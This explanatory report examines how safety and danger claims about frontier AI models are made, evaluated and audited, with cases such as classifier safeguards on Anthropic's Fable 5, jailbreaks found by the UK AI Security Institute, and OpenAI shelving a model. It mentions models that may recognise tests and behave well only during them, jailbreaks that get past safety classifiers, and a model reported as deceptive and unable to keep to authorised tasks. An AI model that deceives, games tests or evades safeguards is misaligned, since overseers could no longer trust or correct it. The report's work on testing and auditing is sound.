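# Testing safety claims about powerful AI systems and keeping restrictions proportionate to the risk shown

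## What safety claims are and who relies on them

A safety claim is a statement that an AI model, its safeguards or its developer's practices keep a specified risk below a specified level. A danger claim is a statement that a model, or a flaw in its safeguards, creates a serious risk, given as the reason for a restriction. Companies make safety claims when they release a model. Governments make danger claims when they want a model taken off the market, and companies occasionally make them about their own products. Outsiders can seldom check either kind of claim on their own, because whoever makes it usually also holds the evidence.

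Most of these claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance across a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, instead covers broadly trained models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large model from 2025 therefore stays above the legal threshold even after it has fallen too far behind newer models to meet the first definition. The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

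The developer is the company that trains such a model or substantially extends one. A hospital that buys access to a model and offers it through a chat window is a customer. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The think tank Brookings estimates that there are about five to eight of these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Four kinds of safety claim

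"This model cannot help a beginner make a nerve agent" is a capability claim. It concerns what the model could do for someone who tried hard to get the most out of it. Such claims are about uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools that person has. Uplift therefore depends on which other tools count. A new model that only equals its rivals gives no uplift over them but may give a great deal over a search engine. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave internet search engines as its example of another tool in the June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5. SB 53 disregards information that people can get elsewhere in similar form, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model. For one kind of biological weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic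 risks, suggests comparison with a world that has only the AI models of 2023.

Companies turn capability claims into rules by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets one at a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. A higher threshold applies to a model that could give a well-funded team the expertise of a specialist when perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have that expertise. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds but lets them decide where to set them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

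Capability claims have become harder to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company in that position has to make a safeguard claim instead, namely that people may try to misuse the model but the company blocks them.

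Developers often block dangerous requests with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects them and stops the main model from answering. Fable 5's classifiers send most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to an older and less capable model. Anthropic tuned them cautiously, so they also catch harmless questions. It reported that they step in during fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. People who want a dangerous answer look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Developers fear universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful tasks, far more than narrow ones, which work on only a few.

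How far a claim about a safeguard can be trusted depends on who has tried to break the safeguard. A chart in Anthropic's launch post shows the classifiers keeping Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers. Outside hackers working for rewards tried for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got further, as Anthropic acknowledged in the same post. The institute's Xander Davies wrote on launch day that his team had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days, the team had extended it to some multi-step attacks.

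Conduct claims, such as "The model does not deceive its users or sabotage their work", concern what a model does when no one asks it to misbehave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several numbered claims of this kind, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it expects little harm from the misbehaviour it already knows about. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is a serious gap because a model that can detect tests could behave well only during them, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

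The last kind of claim is about the organisation, such as "we followed our own safety policy, and we secured the weights." Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. Questioning the model cannot confirm such a claim, so Brundage and colleagues want examiners to look at a company's security, its internal use of AI and its decision-making as well. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review does not assess outcomes, so a company could pass it and still have misjudged its model.

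### Danger claims need evidence too

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the public. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 50 partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. According to the published evidence, Mythos had found thousands of software flaws, one of them 27 years old, and had built 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two by Anthropic's previous flagship model.

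In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this "a highlight reel". Anthropic had not published how often the model raised false alarms, and if a tool reports thousands of flaws that don't exist, skilled people still have to pick out the real ones. They added that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of the published finds with smaller, public models. Mythos may therefore have added less danger than the finds alone suggest, though a flaw is easier to find once somebody has described it. Schneier and Lie took Anthropic's restraint as a sign of seriousness, but objected that nobody outside the company could judge whether its decision was right.

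Two months later Anthropic made both kinds of claim about one model. It released Fable 5 to everyone as safe, and reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The two claims are consistent as long as the classifiers resist jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if Fable 5 is easy to jailbreak, it carries much of the risk that kept Mythos 5 from general release. Three days after the launch the US government barred foreigners from both models and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

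### What mistakes cost, and whom

Anyone who acts on a claim can err by believing a false one or rejecting a true one. The consequences of these errors are reversed for danger claims. Believing a false danger claim does much the same damage as rejecting a true safety claim, since either way people lose a model they could have used safely.

| Who relies on the claim | Cost of believing a false safety claim | Cost of rejecting a true safety claim |
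|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm from errors or attacks; for a business, possible liability for careless use | Loss of a useful tool, perhaps overnight |
| Rival firms | Customers lost to a competitor that spent less on safety | Restrictions that spread to their own sound products |
| Governments | Harm they had the power to prevent | Ineffective rules that are hard to undo, and less trust in the next warning |
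| Insurers | Payouts they never priced in | Premiums from business they could have covered |
| The public | Injury to people who never used the model | Slower medical research and weaker cyber-defence |

Rival firms are the least obvious group that relies on safety claims. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which careful developers pay for real precautions while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful developers are at a disadvantage. Rivals' claims can also affect a company's own safety decisions. Anthropic has promised that, for its most capable models, it will match competitors' protections, and delay its own work until it does, if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk. A convincing false claim by those competitors could therefore delay Anthropic's work by months unnecessarily.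 If Anthropic wrongly doubted a true claim, the promise would not take effect, and it might go ahead with weaker protections than its competitors.

Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new, possibly enormous and poorly measured. An insurer that does this no longer has to tell true safety claims from false ones, but businesses that want to use a sound model go without cover.

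Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. These errors are seldom equally easy to repair. For example, a government can lift a suspension, but nobody can retrieve model weights once they have been stolen.

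### Three requirements

A safety claim is independently testable if someone with no stake in it could get the evidence and find it false. A claim about how often a specific safeguard stops a specific kind of request can be tested this way, provided that an outsider gets the access needed to count how many of those requests are stopped. The claim "our model is safe" can't be, because no result would contradict it.

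The law prohibits only some false safety claims. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also forbids large developers to mislead about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a claim can be wrong and still lawful. Nobody can show that a claim is wrong without the evidence behind it.

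A restriction based on a safety claim should be proportionate, meaning that it should serve its aim, be no heavier than needed, and do less harm than it prevents. California's legislators included a related idea in the preamble of SB 53, asking developers to take care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. It requires notice, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker, reasons and review. Anthropic appealed to something close to this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". As a company under an order, Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. The same principle applies when a company is audited. Brundage and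 colleagues would give the company a structured chance to correct an auditor's factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions.

A safety claim can be correct even when the restriction based on it is disproportionate and the procedure for imposing it is unfair. In an invented case, a government agency announces that a model named Heron can write working attack code for one brand of hospital infusion pump. The agency publishes its prompts so that others can test the claim, and an independent university laboratory reruns them and gets the same code. That evening the agency orders Heron's maker to shut the model down for everybody, including translators and schoolteachers. The order is disproportionate because a filter on questions about the pump would have been enough. The procedure is unfair because the agency gives no warning or reasons and allows no appeal.

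### Who does the testing

A developer's internal team usually tests first. It knows the model best and has full access to it, but it works for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Internal testing can still be effective. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026 it met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks for its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders who look for them in return for rewards.

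Private evaluators, both firms and non-profits, bring an outside perspective. But they often depend on the developer for access, and the developer can influence when and what they test and what they publish. Government institutes have more standing. Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (a Commerce Department centre renamed CAISSI in 2026) with finding problems that developers then dealt with before release. Outsiders benefit less if the results stay private, and in June 2026 US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

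An audit is broader than an evaluation, which measures something such as how often a model completes a hacking task. Auditors examine a company's records, technology and conduct to check whether its statements are accurate and it meets the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for how much confidence an audit deserves.

The newest participants are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work with a developer and have access much like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that his company had begun working with them and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, recommended similar steps across the industry. He also wants embedded evaluators, testing and auditing written into law. Employee-like access addresses the old complaint that outsiders see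 too little, but evaluators who work that closely with a company may find it harder to stay independent.

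## How developers support their safety claims today

Frontier developers support their safety claims with three kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a company sets capability thresholds and commits to safeguards for models that reach them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report covers all of a company's models and estimates how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place. Examining a claim about a single Anthropic model requires all three, because the threshold is in the framework, the test results are in the system card and the fullest account of the safeguards is in the risk report.

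### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In its notes on the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

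*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, took effect on 8 July and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, control which users get exemptions, reward outsiders who find jailbreaks and protect the weights from theft. The industry-wide recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

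Anthropic says it does not bind itself to all of its own recommendations because a careful company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, and outsiders cannot easily test it because it depends on what competitors would do.

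The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical if it could open up new ones. In biology, High roughly means helping novices to make known weapons, and Critical includes helping experts to develop new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI reported in the system card for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a life sciences model, that the model had reached High in biology and chemistry but not Critical.

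Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added one for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. When a model reaches certain levels, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) before releasing the model.

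### System cards and risk reports

System cards vary greatly in length. In late 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies sometimes said they had run a test and learned from it but didn't give the results, and that Google did this more often.

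Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly available models, as well as any model used only inside the company that poses significantly more risk than earlier ones in certain areas, such as automated AI research. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also report where its practice departed from what the previous report described.

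That last duty has already led to an embarrassing disclosure. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, according to the August risk report, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. As a result, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Readers of the February report could not have discovered the gap. It became public because Anthropic found it, whether by looking or by chance, and had committed to publishing such things.

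### How a test result becomes a release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, gives an unusually full account of the process. Staff begin testing while the model is still in training. They test several snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version trained to answer harmful requests too. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may still be able to give detailed information about it, so testers need a version that seldom refuses.

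The evidence comes from automated tests, from experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model, and sometimes from uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model. For some of the automated tests, Anthropic has set in advance a score that it will treat as notable. Staff decide whether the model has crossed a threshold by weighing all the results and the trend across snapshots, so passing one of these scores does not settle the question by itself. That decision determines which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic explains in the system card how the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report.

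The people who make the final decisions work for the company. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and this officer and the chief executive together judge whether a risk report is adequate. They then send the report and the internal criticism of it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the decision themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose.

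OpenAI also combines tests with expert opinion. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model. The specialists separately scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and a novice. OpenAI included these scores in its overall assessment before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

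### Three arguments for release

The simplest argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If that is true, it doesn't matter whether anyone can bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. A company that publishes a model's weights has little else to rely on, because users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained copies of its gpt-oss models further for dangerous tasks before publishing the weights in 2025, to estimate how capable a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to criticise the method and changed the training in response.

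This argument becomes weaker as models approach a threshold, even a numerical one. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not produced a sustained doubling, and three weeks later it said the same of Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* when Anthropic again decided that a model had not crossed this threshold. The evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because faster research does not translate exactly into faster progress, but it leaves little margin.

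A second argument relies on safeguards. Anthropic uses it for known biological and chemical weapons, where it believes that its classifiers, access controls, security and rapid response to jailbreaks make the risk of catastrophe low, "but still not negligible". This argument depends on whether the safeguards work and are switched on, so evidence about the model's knowledge of viruses is mostly irrelevant to it. That is why the 11-month gap was serious, even though it concerned contractors and not the public.

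The third argument, which several companies made in 2025, is that they could not rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for this reason. It now routinely takes this approach, and "conservatively" treats its recent models as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds. The precaution is sensible because it lets the company act on a danger without first having to prove it. But Anthropic notes that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders may therefore get less published evidence about what a model can do just as the dangerous ability becomes more likely.

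### The biological-weapons judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic treats it as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". CB-1 is the company's lower weapons threshold, which covers known weapons, and CB-2 is the higher one, which covers new weapons. To cross CB-2, a model has to stand in for the specialist at every stage, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

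Anthropic's reasoning for Opus 5.5 relies mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in that model. The judgement on Opus 5.5 is therefore no more reliable than the judgement on Mythos 5.1.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's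 models a 4. The experts also rated the scenarios as largely feasible.

The chemists' wide disagreement could mean that one of them used the model badly, asked it for something it happened to be bad at, or had higher standards. With so few raters, it is hard to know which. A median would hide the disagreement, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it.

Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, ran the test closest to the CB-2 threshold. Biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. If the model can replace scarce expertise, the generalists should do about as well as the specialists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists',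 and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

This result casts some doubt on the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 cannot substitute for specialists. Frontier Design Group judged that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agrees. But the participants only wrote plans for a defensive task and did not have to make anything work in a laboratory. The specialists also noticed technical problems that the model had missed, including a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. An attacker who missed a problem like that might fail.

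Automated tests covered narrower skills, and three of them concern CB-1. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On virology questions that include images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did badly at designing DNA fragments that could slip past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. For CB-2, Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave the model two problems in predicting what biological sequences do, and compared its results on one of them with those of 57 skilled people. Such problems test one step in making a new weapon, whereas the threshold concerns the whole process.

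### What rests on judgement

Anthropic gave four reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2: weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Testers saw the model guess at dose figures and get quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. These weaknesses are real obstacles for a would-be attacker, but none has a numerical cutoff, so staff have to decide when a weakness is no longer serious enough to keep a model below the threshold.

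Two details in the card make the decision harder to rely on. Testers generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version, so the finished model may be somewhat better than the one the experts rated. Anthropic also writes that it is working to remedy the overconfidence and lack of originality. That is good for its scientific customers, but its safety claim depends on those same weaknesses.

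Each comparison also builds on the last. In June Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then judged Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Each comparison may be fair, but several modest steps from an uncertain starting point could cross the threshold without any one of them looking important. Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, only weeks before it released Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". It published a marked-up copy, so outsiders can at least compare the wording.

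The same problem came up with Mythos 5.2 in November. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion. He doubted the method because he was not convinced it would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

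### What a reader can and cannot check

A reader can check whether Anthropic applied its published definition and whether its conclusion fits the scores it reports. The Mythos 5.1 card includes the rating scales and a chart of each expert's ratings. Outsiders cannot judge whether a 2 should have been a 3, or whether better prompting would have got better answers from the model, because the card omits the scenarios and the conversations behind the ratings. Ordinary users cannot rerun the tests on Fable 5.1 either, because its classifiers block much of what the experts asked.

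Outside testing fills less of this gap than the launch announcement might suggest. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Frontier Design and METR had tested the model before release. METR (2026) examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, and did not look at biology. METR had ten business days of access, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR stated that it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

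Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2 had limited effect on the model's safeguards. The company still applied the expanded biological safeguards that it had introduced with Fable 5, and it promises much the same in its policy for a model above CB-2. If Anthropic had placed the model above CB-2, the main effect would have been to raise the standard it recommends to the industry, which would probably include security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves. The company would also have had to discuss in its next risk report whether it met that standard.

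*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this gap between what developers conclude and what they do. It proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, each triggered by partial evidence specified in advance. Developers would have less room to reinterpret a result after seeing it, and outsiders could tell why a company had tightened its safeguards. Choosing the triggers would still require judgement, but it would happen before a finished model was waiting for release.

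### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

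The case is evidence that a company's own tests can stop a commercially valuable product. It is weaker evidence that the tests are good, because to judge them outsiders would need to know the standard, the model's scores and how close earlier models had come to failing. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a company that shelves a model has less occasion to publish those details. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, readers would want both models' scores on the same tests, including tests that OpenAI had not used while fixing it.

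Anthropic's judgement on Opus 5.5 was about what the model could do, and safeguards could make up for a mistake in that judgement. OpenAI's decision depended on how its model behaved, and a filter on questions about viruses would not stop a model from misleading the person it is working for.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators expect operators to state in advance how much risk they will accept. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

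Low marks against nuclear standards are perhaps unsurprising in such a young industry, so the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. Such a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, by doing only what at least one developer had already promised to do.

| What the criteria covered | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
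|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them, a problem that also arises with CB-2. Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" to reserve the right to decide later whether to take a step as important as pausing development.

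The scores measure what companies promise, so a company could score well and break its commitments, or score badly and be careful in practice. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The ratings also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. The new policy added risk reports, which would probably score well under the criteria, but dropped the promise to pause, so Anthropic's score could have moved either way. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company conduct more broadly. The best grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

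### What the law requires developers to publish

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and lawmakers have since built on them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. These fines could encourage developers to commit to less in their frameworks.

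Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union. Breaking a promise in the policy is therefore not necessarily illegal, though it may be if the compliance framework contains the same promise.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

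Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice disclose more to regulators than to the public. They can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each such model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore see less of the evidence under the code than under SB 53.

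### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic lists four main reasons for removing material from a public risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. In biology, public safety is the strongest reason, because a full record of how an expert obtained dangerous help from a model would also help an attacker. It is a weaker reason for withholding the number of experts, the instructions they received or the score that would have changed the decision. Intellectual property covers training methods and model design, which competitors would like to see.

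OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and to submit their findings for approval before publishing them, citing confidentiality and factual accuracy. Contract terms it has published treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an assessor who finds something alarming before a launch generally needs the company's permission to describe it.

SB 53 allows companies to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in its risk reports and to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. Its policy requires an outside review of a report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that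 has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides whether the redactions are that heavy.

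## Restating a claim so that evidence could refute it

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026, Anthropic claimed that the model's safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". This may well have been true, but two laboratories checking the claim would probably run different tests, and they could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

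*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) suggests that a claim is ready to check once a reader can identify its subject, its scope, the threat, the threshold, the evidence and the decision that depends on it. Anthropic's sentence has a subject and some evidence, since the statement mentions thousands of hours of testing. To design a test, a laboratory has to specify the system, the harm, the attacker, the comparison, the numerical limit, the confidence required, the period, and the result that would prove the claim wrong.

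### From a sentence to a test

Fable 5 consists of several parts, so a tester has to decide whether to count answers from the older fallback model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier by 1 July, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), so a result from June may not hold for the July version.

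Anthropic also monitors use and shuts down attacks that it detects, so testers whose accounts can't be banned face only some of the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting testers keep their accounts but telling them when they would have been banned. The developer then counts the time an attacker would have needed to get a new account as part of the attack.

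A safety claim should specify both the harm and the attacker. A classifier may be good at catching questions about viruses but poor at catching requests for attack code, and it may stop a beginner but not a professional. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They want testers who are, on average, more competent than such a novice, so that any error overstates the risk.

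The comparison is the hardest part of the claim to test. "Any previously deployed model" covers far more models than anyone will test. A weak model also gives few dangerous answers because it doesn't know them, so simply counting those answers would make its safeguards look more effective than they are. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. The tester then needs a copy of both models without safeguards, which a rival company is unlikely to provide. A practical test would compare Fable 5 with one earlier Anthropic model, though it would check a much narrower claim than the original.

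A safeguard that blocked every question would win any such comparison. Users' complaints about overly broad safeguards show only that the classifiers block harmless questions, though Anthropic mentioned them as a sign of the safeguards' strength. The test also needs a limit on how many harmless questions a safeguard can block.

"Substantially" has to be replaced with a number. According to Poireault's article, the new classifier blocks the technique behind the government's order "in over 99% of cases". That is more precise, but it covers only one technique, and a reader would need to know what counts as a case. If an attacker could retry freely, and each try had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries would be about 63 per cent. The number also needs a justification. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier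 AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists weaknesses in a worked example, including a target of 1 in 10,000 that has no derivation and no assessment of confidence.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The blog Safe Autonomy describes a related tool, the safety performance indicator, which ties a measurement and a threshold to one claim. The claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold.

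Here is one way to complete the example, with invented figures.

| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| System | Fable 5 as sold on 1 July 2026, able to run code, with all safeguards on; answers from Opus 4.8 count, and each ban costs the tester time |
| Harm | Working attack code, for 100 requests on a sealed list |
| Attacker | 60 programmers with no security training, each with 40 hours and $1,000 |
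| Comparison | Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards; half the testers, chosen at random, use each model |
| Numerical limit | Average score on Fable 5 no more than a quarter of the score on Opus 4.8, with no more than 5% of a list of harmless requests blocked |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Period | Until 30 September 2026 or the next change to the safeguards, whichever comes first |
| Overturning result | The whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the scores lies above one quarter, or the safeguards block too many harmless requests |

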